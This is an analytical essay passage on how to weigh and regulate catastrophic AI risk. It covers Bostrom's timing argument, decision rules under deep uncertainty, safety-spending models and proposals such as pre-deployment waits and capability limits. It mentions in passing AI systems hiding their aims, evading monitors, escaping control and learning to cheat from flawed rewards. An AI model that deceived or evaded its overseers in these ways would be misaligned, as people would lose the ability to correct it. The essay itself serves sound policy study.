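Bostrom deliberately left out future generations. He said on the forum that he would not endorse the person-affecting standpoint as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He had also planned to analyse the impersonal standpoint, but warned that he might never do so. Häggström calls the restriction a deniability clause and thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing to publish this half first.

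Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a small chance of immortality. Suppose someone had offered a medieval society a 5% chance of 1,400-year lives and a 95% chance of extinction. Accepting would have raised its members' expected remaining years from 25 to 70, but almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born. Most people who think the society should have refused must believe that later generations matter, or that its members would have wanted humanity to continue.

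Another commenter developed the point from one of Bostrom's footnotes. Like Jones's model, the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certain death for 97% of people and long life for the rest. Nearly everyone would reject the certain deaths, yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. This explains why the certain deaths seem so repugnant, but it doesn't give someone who cares about the future a reason to accept the gamble.

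In his earlier work, Bostrom took the impersonal standpoint, arguing in 2003 that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point at no less than 100 million lives, which implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. By this arithmetic, a one-year delay that led to 62 million deaths would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by just that amount.

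The new paper changes Bostrom's emphasis more than his position. His 2014 book, according to Grace's summary, already noted that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century. Häggström doesn't think Bostrom has become less worried about extinction either. But in 2016 Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking the impersonal arithmetic literally, and he feels this even more strongly about the new paper.

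Both standpoints are open to good objections in their pure form. One forum commenter complained that including 10²³ possible people makes the billions now living count for almost nothing. The commenter also doubted that most people care much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and surveys in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka replied that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if those already alive led happy lives. Both could be right if people care about humanity's future, but much less than about their own families.

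A third commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested a compromise of that kind by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. The table compares this with the other views. In every row, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The last row also assumes, purely for illustration, a 0.1% chance that other dangers end humanity in each year of waiting.

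| Whose interests count, and the cost of waiting | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, if 2.5% of them die each year | 8 months | 19% |
| People alive now, if 0.9% of them die each year | 9½ years | 7% |
| As in the first row, but people give up a tenth of their life expectancy | 11 years | 6% |
| Everyone who might ever live | 29 years | 0.9% |

In the compromise, each person's life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance that the launch kills everyone falls by two-thirds.

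## How to decide when no probability can be trusted

The waits in that table all start from a 20% risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group ended with that estimate, but the sceptical group ended with 0.12%. Anyone who starts from 0.12% should launch at once in every row. The groups remained this far apart even though the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the typical worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

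The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why nobody can settle such a dispute in the usual ways. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from thousands of past crashes. Astronomers can work out how often a huge asteroid will hit the Earth because they have seen many small impacts and understand the physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no reliable theory of it, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement.

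Track records don't help much either. The essay compares two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling from their results which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

These arguments cast as much doubt on very low estimates as on high ones. The essay still puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, arguing that governments shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People who would die in a catastrophe could just as fairly ask developers to justify their low estimates.

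### One table and several rules

Suppose AI is either safe or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that developing it as fast as possible would end in catastrophe. A society can develop it fast, develop it in stages with tests before each more capable system, or stop. Staging loses 20 of the 100 units of benefit. If AI is dangerous, the tests reveal this only after an accident that causes a loss of 60 units. These payoffs are invented.

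| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged | 80 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under the *maximin* rule, people compare the worst result of each option and choose the option whose worst result is least bad, so this society stops developing AI. Under the opposite rule, *maximax*, they compare the best results and favour fast development.

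*Minimax regret* chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in hindsight. If AI turns out to be safe, stopping development falls short by 100 units and staging it by 20. If AI turns out to be dangerous, stopping was the best choice, and staging falls short by 60 units and fast development by 1,000. The rule therefore favors staging, whose greatest possible regret is 60 units, compared with 100 for stopping and 1,000 for fast development.

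Unlike these rules, expected value requires a probability. If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, fast development has an expected value of 100 − 1,100p and staging has one of 80 − 140p. Fast development is the best choice when p is below about 2.1%, staging is best from there up to about 57%, and stopping is best above that.

At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, fast development is worth 98.7 and staging 79.8. At the worried group's estimate of 20%, fast development is worth −120 and staging 52. Averaging the two estimates doesn't settle the choice, because the answer depends on which average is used. The ordinary average is 10%, which favours staging. The geometric mean, which treats ten times higher and ten times lower as equal distances, is about 1.5%, which favours fast development.

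Another suggestion is to treat every possibility as equally likely when there is no information about probabilities. That puts the danger at 50%, where staging is worth 10 and narrowly beats stopping. But the result depends on how the possibilities are worded. If someone divides "dangerous" into "people misuse it" and "people lose control of it", two of the three possibilities are dangerous. The danger is then two-thirds, staging is worth −13, and society should stop. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this principle essentially arbitrary.

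### Working with a range

*Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) uses the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which the parties to a decision don't know, or don't agree on, how likely the possible futures are. Lempert works at RAND, where he helped develop a method for such cases called *robust decision making*. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) applied it to sustainable development. Analysts start with a policy, test it in a very large number of plausible futures, look for those in which it does badly, then revise the policy and test it again. An ordinary analysis instead looks for the policy that best suits the most likely future. The aim of robust decision making is a near-term policy that does acceptably well across the whole range of futures, often one that people can change as they learn more.

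The payoff table is far simpler than the computer models used for this, but it illustrates the reasoning. If every level of danger from 0.12% to 20% is plausible, fast development does best at the bottom of the range but falls 172 units short of staging at the top. Stopping is always at least 52 units short of the best option, and nearly 99 units short at the bottom of the range. Staging is never more than 19 units short. The two groups of forecasters could therefore both accept staging without agreeing on a probability.

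This agreement would still require the sceptics to give up almost a fifth of the benefit they expect, to guard against a danger they put at about one in 800. Robustness is worth something to people who doubt their own numbers, but a sceptic who trusts the 0.12% estimate has no reason to give up so much for it.

The method is more useful for showing which assumption matters most. Staging does well here because it limits the loss to 60. If the tests caught the danger so late that the loss was 500, staging would have the highest expected value only if the probability of danger was between about 4% and 14%. Minimax regret would favour stopping if that loss exceeded 100. The sceptics and the worried could then argue about whether tests would catch a dangerous system in time, instead of about the probability of doom. That question is also hard, especially if a capable system can hide its aims,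 as Häggström fears, but people can study it with experiments.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also ends by recommending policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Staging fails the second requirement because it loses 20 units if AI is safe. A reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Fast development fails that requirement by a much wider margin.

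### When the worst case should decide

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that people should act against a serious threat before science has established how likely it is. International law and many national legal systems have adopted some form of it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat to humanity from AI is the kind of scientifically unsettled danger the principle covers, so the principle could in theory require regulation. But "act" might mean anything from a warning label to a ban. Maximin is a more exact version, and in the table it means giving up all the benefits of AI however unlikely the danger is.

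The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only in special circumstances. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a narrower precautionary principle. Under it, people should avoid the worst case if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and can hardly accept the worst outcome. Gardiner added that the threat must be credible. In his example, which Sunstein quotes, you choose between one option that ends in either winning $100 or being shot, and another that ends in either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

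The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If Jones's model is right, the condition could hold for extra wealth but not for longer lives.

Whether people care little about the gain also depends on which options they are comparing. Moving from fast development to staging gives up 20 units to avoid a loss of 1,000, which is fairly close to Gardiner's example. Moving from staging to stopping gives up 80 to avoid a loss of 60. His conditions therefore support the first move much better than the second, even though maximin selects stopping when applied to the whole table.

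Gardiner's critics doubt that any single principle can capture what precaution means. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several separate practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does. For instance, a captain who slows down in fog is being cautious but isn't following maximin, which would keep the ship in port.

### Danger on every side

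Sunstein's best-known objection is that the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, applies this objection to catastrophes. Research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or cause it, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose for halting progress towards superintelligence. Mistakenly continuing leads to extinction, while a nation that mistakenly halts loses economic, medical and scientific benefits and may fall behind rivals that cheat or refuse to sign.

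The zeros in the "stop" row leave all this out. If an engineered pandemic that causes a loss of 1,000 units could happen whichever option society chooses, the worst result in every row is at least that bad, and society can no longer use maximin to choose between stopping and staging. Phillips-Robins makes the same complaint about real pandemic policy, where no measure removes the possibility of disaster.

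Gardiner's credibility requirement excludes far-fetched disasters, but Phillips-Robins thinks it reintroduces probabilities. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Anyone who sets such thresholds is already using probabilities, and might as well use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

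Phillips-Robins goes further and calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea for policymakers. People who say that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway still take the subway, so they must think an attack is very unlikely. A government also has to choose, because doing nothing is one of its options. The economist Milton Friedman argued on similar grounds that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event.

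Sunstein replies that people's choices can show what they believe without showing that they have any basis for believing it. One could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises. He also cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who said that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the figure.

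Both sides are partly right, and the table makes their disagreement look smaller. A society that chooses staging acts as if it had estimated the probability of catastrophe, but that estimate can be as wide as 2% to 57%. People may have good reasons to believe the probability is somewhere in that range without having good reasons to choose a specific figure such as 10%.

### Sunstein's partial defence

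In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive under certain conditions. His 2024 article develops the case where probabilities are missing. Officials may still be able to say how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it.

He compares an option that yields 10 or −5 with one that yields 15 or −6. Maximin selects the first, but if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, it is foolish to give up the chance of the extra 5. If that difference is a matter of life and death, maximin looks much better. Officials can make this comparison without probabilities if they can judge how large the differences are. In the payoff table, the comparison gives them a strong reason to reject fast development but little reason to stop.

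Sunstein also recommends *breakeven analysis* when people know only the limits of a range. If a new technology costs $500 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion, officials shouldn't ban it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Similarly, a society sure that the danger from AI lay between 3% and 50% could choose staging without narrowing the range.

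This defence is weaker when a society faces many hazards. Sunstein asks readers to imagine a society with 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards, each with a possible catastrophe and no known probability. Even if each precaution is cheap, a society that pays for a thousand of them may have nothing left for anything else. It would have to decide which hazards to deal with first, and that seems hard to do without some view about which are more likely.

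*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a better basis for caution than missing probabilities is that some people reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. A simple way to represent this is to square the probability of the good outcome, so that a 90% chance of safety counts as 81%. In the payoff table, someone who weighs outcomes this way would switch from fast development to staging at a danger of about 1% instead of 2%, and to stopping at about 35% instead of 57%. They give the worst case more weight than expected value does but, unlike maximin, still consider the other outcomes.

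### The dismal theorem

The table also assumes that nothing worse than −1,000 can happen. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how much an analysis can depend on such a limit. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), he notes that scientists have to estimate how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and that this estimate may be wrong. Allowing for the error makes extreme outcomes more likely than an ordinary bell curve implies, which gives the distribution a *fat tail*.

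Phillips-Robins illustrates this with the warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Scientists estimate about a 5% chance that it would exceed five degrees. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is little chance of more than about six degrees, but if they have a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%.

In the standard formulas for utility, the harm from losing income can grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. To see what happens when a fat tail meets a limitless harm, suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, and smaller chances of losing 10,000, 100,000 and so on. If each step is a hundred times less likely than the one before, the expected loss settles down:

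0.01 × 1,000 + 0.0001 × 10,000 + 0.000001 × 100,000 + … = 10 + 1 + 0.1 + … ≈ 11.1.

If each step is only half as likely as the one before, it does not:

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 10,000 + 0.0025 × 100,000 + … = 10 + 50 + 250 + …

The sum grows without limit, so society should apparently give up almost all its income to make the catastrophe slightly less likely. Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem*.

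William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters greatly, but concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. It holds only if the distribution has a sufficiently fat tail and the loss can grow fast enough without limit. Otherwise, the expected loss may be large but is finite, and ordinary analysis still works.

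Extinction seems to set a limit on losses, since nobody can lose more than everything. Phillips-Robins adds that people accept some risk of death for other benefits, so they don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. But the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is. If fast development of dangerous AI causes a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, staging becomes the better choice when the probability of danger is 0.2% instead of 2.1%. With a loss of a million units, the threshold falls to 0.002%. The same sensitivity explained why Growiec and Prettner's risk cutoff was so much lower than Jones's. Nordhaus's reply keeps the method usable, but the analyst's choice of limit determines much of the decision.

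### Tiny chances of enormous harm

If the possible loss is large enough, even a far-fetched danger could decide policy. A stranger might demand your wallet and threaten to destroy a trillion lives by magic if you refuse. You think the threat is extremely unlikely to be real, but a trillion lives multiplied by a tiny probability may still be worth more than the contents of your wallet. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

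Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that would collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone might have justified banning accelerators.

This reasoning is harder to reject than it looks. Phillips-Robins describes a choice between surely saving one life and having a 99.999% chance of saving a million. Almost everyone prefers the chance of saving a million. Making success slightly less likely again, in exchange for a vastly larger number of lives, seems better still, and the same trade seems good at every later step. After about 1.4 million steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. People must either accept that gamble or refuse one of the trades, although each trade looked good on its own.

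Phillips-Robins proposes giving less credence to extravagant claims. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis. If the probability falls faster than the claimed benefit rises, a bigger claim has a lower expected value. This answers the mugger, who can promise more without giving more evidence. It works less well for dangers such as a large asteroid, where there is good evidence that the harm would be enormous. Phillips-Robins therefore wants officials to start with the calculation, but also to give a convincing argument in words whenever the result depends mainly on a tiny probability.

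*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares the case for making extinction a top priority to Pascal's wager. The comparison fits someone who would halt AI over a one-in-a-billion chance because trillions of future lives are at stake, but it doesn't fit most of the expert dispute. The sceptics' 0.12% is twelve times the 1-in-10,000 risk of death that American agencies consider worth paying to remove. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it progressed rapidly, and 2% if it progressed slowly. The essay's reply would be that these numbers have no sound basis. That may be right, but it is a different objection from saying that they are tiny.

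### What waiting is worth

If better information is coming, a society might put off the decision. Waiting is especially valuable when one option can't be undone. If a society could recover from fast development of a dangerous AI, losing only 50 units instead of 1,000, fast development would be better than staging at any probability of danger. Most of the case for caution in the table depends on the assumption that a society couldn't recover from that mistake.

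Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many sectors can adopt a promising new technology while society learns how dangerous it is. The best path is gradual adoption, which typically starts slowly and then speeds up. In the model, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A faster-growing technology can do more damage, so it becomes more valuable to learn about the danger before relying on it, even though the technology also has more to offer. Firms don't follow the best path by themselves if other people bear part of the damage.

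The payoff table can give a rough idea of how long a wait is worthwhile. Suppose that by the end of the wait people would know for certain whether AI is dangerous, and would then develop it fast if it was safe and stop if it wasn't. At a 10% chance of danger, this is worth 90 units before any loss from delay, compared with 66 for staging now. If each year of delay loses 3% of the benefits, a wait of up to ten years is worthwhile. At a 20% chance of danger the limit is 14 years, and at the sceptics' 0.12% it is less than five months.

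So the case for waiting also depends on the probability nobody can agree on. Until 2023, the American government's guidance on regulation let agencies defer a decision while they gathered data, but it included a warning that delay has costs too. Sunstein points out that the lack of information that makes delay attractive usually makes its costs impossible to calculate. If the delay is in curing diseases, people die in the meantime, which is why the best wait in Bostrom's models is often so short.

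In practice, waiting would also provide far less than certainty. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration expected events before 2030 to do little to settle their disagreement, so a society that merely lets time pass may learn very little. Staged development has an advantage because each stage produces a system that researchers can study before anyone builds the next.

### What a mere possibility can change

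Under maximin and minimax regret, the mere possibility of catastrophe can change a decision, because neither rule uses probabilities. The result can therefore depend on who lists the possibilities. Someone who favours fast development could add a column for a natural pandemic that only fast-developed AI would stop in time. Fast development is worth 100 in that column, and staging and stopping are each worth −1,000. The greatest regret is now 1,000 for fast development and 1,100 for the other two, so minimax regret favours fast development. In an expected-value calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of that pandemic would alter the comparison by about a thousandth of a unit.

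A catastrophe newly noticed through awareness growth, described in earlier sections, therefore needs some support before it gets its own column in the decision table. Gardiner asks only that it be credible. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) treats unlisted dangers more formally, by giving the unknown possibilities a weight and assuming a limit on how much better or worse one option could do than another if one of those possibilities occurred. Under its version of expected value, the safer option wins if that weight, multiplied by the smallest advantage the safer option would have in such a surprise, exceeds the riskier option's advantage in the listed cases. If fast development is ahead by 10 units in the listed cases, after weighting, and would do at least 500 units worse in a surprise, a weight of more than 2% on the unknown is enough for the safer option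 to win. Somebody still has to choose this weight, although it isn't quite a probability.

| Rule | What people must know about the likelihood of danger | Choice in the original table |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Only that danger is possible | Stop |
| Minimax regret | Only that danger is possible | Staged |
| Gardiner's conditions | That the danger is credible | Staged rather than fast |
| Robust decision making | A plausible range | Staged, for 0.12% to 20% |
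| Expected value | Whether it is below 2%, above 57% or in between | Fast, stop or staged |

Even an expected-value calculation requires a less precise probability than the public argument over doom suggests. With these payoffs, someone who puts the danger at 3% should choose the same policy as someone who puts it at 50%. They would do better to find out whether staging can keep the loss to 60 than to argue over the probability.

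## How to turn the weighing into policy

A legislator who accepts the case for staged development still has to decide what to test, when to test it and what to stop if a test goes badly. Few of the people with power over AI are choosing between allowing it and banning it. Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, though he wants a slower pace. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also ask for limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. Amodei and the two OpenAI leaders disagree about which activity to slow down, and until when.

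Someone who is worried by a scenario can get from it to a measure in four steps:

1. Name the scenario that drives the concern.
2. Find the point where somebody could interrupt it.
3. Work out what the interruption would cost in lost or delayed benefits.
4. Decide in advance what evidence would tighten the measure, and what would relax it.

### A 90-day wait

Amodei published a second essay on pace the same day as OpenAI's, and one of its proposals fits these steps well. It addresses full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help or understanding, and the successor then does the same. *AI 2027* reaches its deadly ending by this route. People could interrupt the process after a company finishes a new model and before putting it to work on the next. Amodei suggests a compulsory wait at that point, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a regulator could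 extend considerably, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026).

Suppose that AI will eventually prevent one death in ten. At 170,000 deaths a day, each day of delay would mean 17,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. A 90-day delay would mean about 1.5 million, or roughly 0.02% of everyone alive. If we count only people alive now, and count each death equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold rises to about 1 in 1,100. Counting years of life instead of deaths would strengthen the case for waiting, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old and a catastrophe would also kill children.

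The actual harm from one wait is probably lower, since doctors could use the finished model during those 90 days. But the waits add up, so after four generations of models the cures would be a year late.

Some people also count losing the lead over China among the drawbacks of restricting AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Limits on computing power or automated research would therefore shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the public release of finished models might barely affect the lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait for them too.

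Anthropic's recent delay is a partial example of the fourth step. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, and Amodei said it would wait longer if security had not improved enough by then. The delay has a date and a condition, but Anthropic itself will judge whether it has met the condition.

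Outsiders could check a condition more easily if it used published measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. A law might double the waiting period once AI does most of the research, and halve it once monitors catch 99 out of 100 violations planted by testers. I invented those thresholds, and real ones would be hard to choose. But if officials set none, they can treat any result, good or bad, as a reason to tighten the rules.

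### How much to spend on safety

A society can also pay to reduce the risk. Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year) by cutting economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of them. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so perhaps similar spending would be reasonable. Jones puts limited weight on the comparison because the pandemic was short and few people believe 4% was the ideal amount.

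He then works out a lower bound from three numbers:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

The 0.01 stands for effectiveness, meaning that if everyone spends 1% more on safety, the risk falls by 0.01% of its current size. The 1% is the risk of extinction over the next two decades. The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, $10 million, divided by yearly consumption of $56,000.

In Jones's full model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

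| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline, spending nothing becomes best if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending can remove only a tenth of it.

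However, the percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of income, or about $88,000 a person at the consumption level he uses. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count ten years of safety work but only one year of its cost. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The lower bound becomes 1.8% of a single year's GDP, or 0.18% a year for ten years.

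That correction is no reason to give up on safety spending, because the result depends on an assumption about effectiveness that no data support. Jones claims only that his lower-bound figure is plausible. In his baseline, spending 0.1% of GDP a year for a decade, about $850 a person in total, would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.997%. If the same money went to unusually good projects and brought the risk down to 0.9%, each person would get $10,000 worth of safety for that $850. The spending might also achieve nothing, for example if there were too few trained researchers to hire, or if their discoveries mainly helped companies build more capable AI.

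A legislature would therefore do better to ask what a particular project would achieve than to vote to spend a share of GDP. Some projects are easy to justify because they would be useful even if AI weren't dangerous. Systems that detect new viruses early and factories that can produce vaccines quickly would limit the harm from a natural pandemic as well as from an attack planned with AI's help. Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips might pay for safety research, which would at least make the companies that create the risk contribute to reducing it.

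### Europe's duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act already has rules based on catastrophic scenarios. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then test the model (including by trying to break its safeguards), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

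A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it agree to write scenarios for each danger and to define in advance how much risk they will accept. The code therefore covers the first and last steps fairly directly, but it leaves much of the judgement to the companies.

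These duties suit a scenario in which a terrorist gets help from a model on sale. The interruption comes before or soon after the model reaches the European market, and the main drawback is that Europeans may get new models later than other people. Medical tools could be among those delayed, though weeks of testing are short compared with the years a clinical trial takes. The rules suit *AI 2027* less well because the trouble there starts with a model that a company uses for its own research, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Amodei's proposal would cover this gap by requiring companies to assess the risks before using a model internally.

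The computing power used to train a model is also a rough guide to its danger. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A threshold of 10²⁶, which California adopted in a 2025 law, would miss most of them, and Europe's lower threshold may eventually miss dangerous models too as training becomes more efficient.

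### Limits that rise with the safeguards

Altman and Brockman propose that AI developers agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and raise it as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

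This limit addresses a different scenario from the European rules. People can no longer follow what an AI is doing well enough to correct it, although nobody has built a weapon and the AI may not have bad aims. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. How long the limit delays the benefits depends on how capable an AI must be to deliver them. Patients would lose little if a model just below the limit can cure most cancers, but if the cures require a superintelligence that no one can follow, they would have to wait until monitoring catches up, which might take decades.

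The proposal is also unfinished. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI does suggest a measure called perplexity, a pretraining score of how well a model predicts text. It is closely related to pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts better.

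Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's own models illustrate this:

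| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Companies could also cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. Even honest companies are hard to compare, because they divide text into units in different ways and test on different data, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

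Kaplan's most serious objection is that the limit could make the scenario more likely. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also worries companies would spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train, and might then make a sudden jump when the limit rose.

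Kaplan would also test the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. He supports outside auditors based at AI companies and a waiting period before companies use a new model to build its successor. These measures fit the scenario better because they address whether people can still oversee a model, which perplexity doesn't measure. But they require much more access to the companies, and a number like perplexity is easier to write into a treaty. OpenAI also wants other evaluations alongside perplexity, so the two companies disagree less than their exchange may suggest.

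### Safeguards that concentrate power

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, warned in July 2026 that a measure against one catastrophe can make another more likely. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on Windows on Theory, he imagines looking back on a disastrous decade and considers what might have caused it. AI might have helped people carry out a devastating attack, or escaped human control. A few people might have used it to take over a democracy, or authoritarian countries might have come to dominate other countries. He thinks the most likely bad outcome is a "hot mess" of several smaller failures with no single cause.

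The first two dangers seem to justify tighter control, such as letting only governments and trusted companies use the best models. The danger of a takeover by a few people is a reason to widen access instead, because those with exclusive access to the best models could gain a large advantage over everyone else. In September, Altman named both loss of control to AI and power in the hands of one person or company as dangers, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

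In one of Barak's stories, people blame AI for job losses, and terrorists then use AI in a serious but limited attack. The American government panics and withdraws all new models from general use, so only the laboratories and the security services have the most advanced AI. Rumours spread about what it can do, China begins a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. The full sequence is unlikely because it has so many steps. The story is still useful to legislators because in it, withdrawing the models as a safety measure turns a limited attack into a catastrophe.

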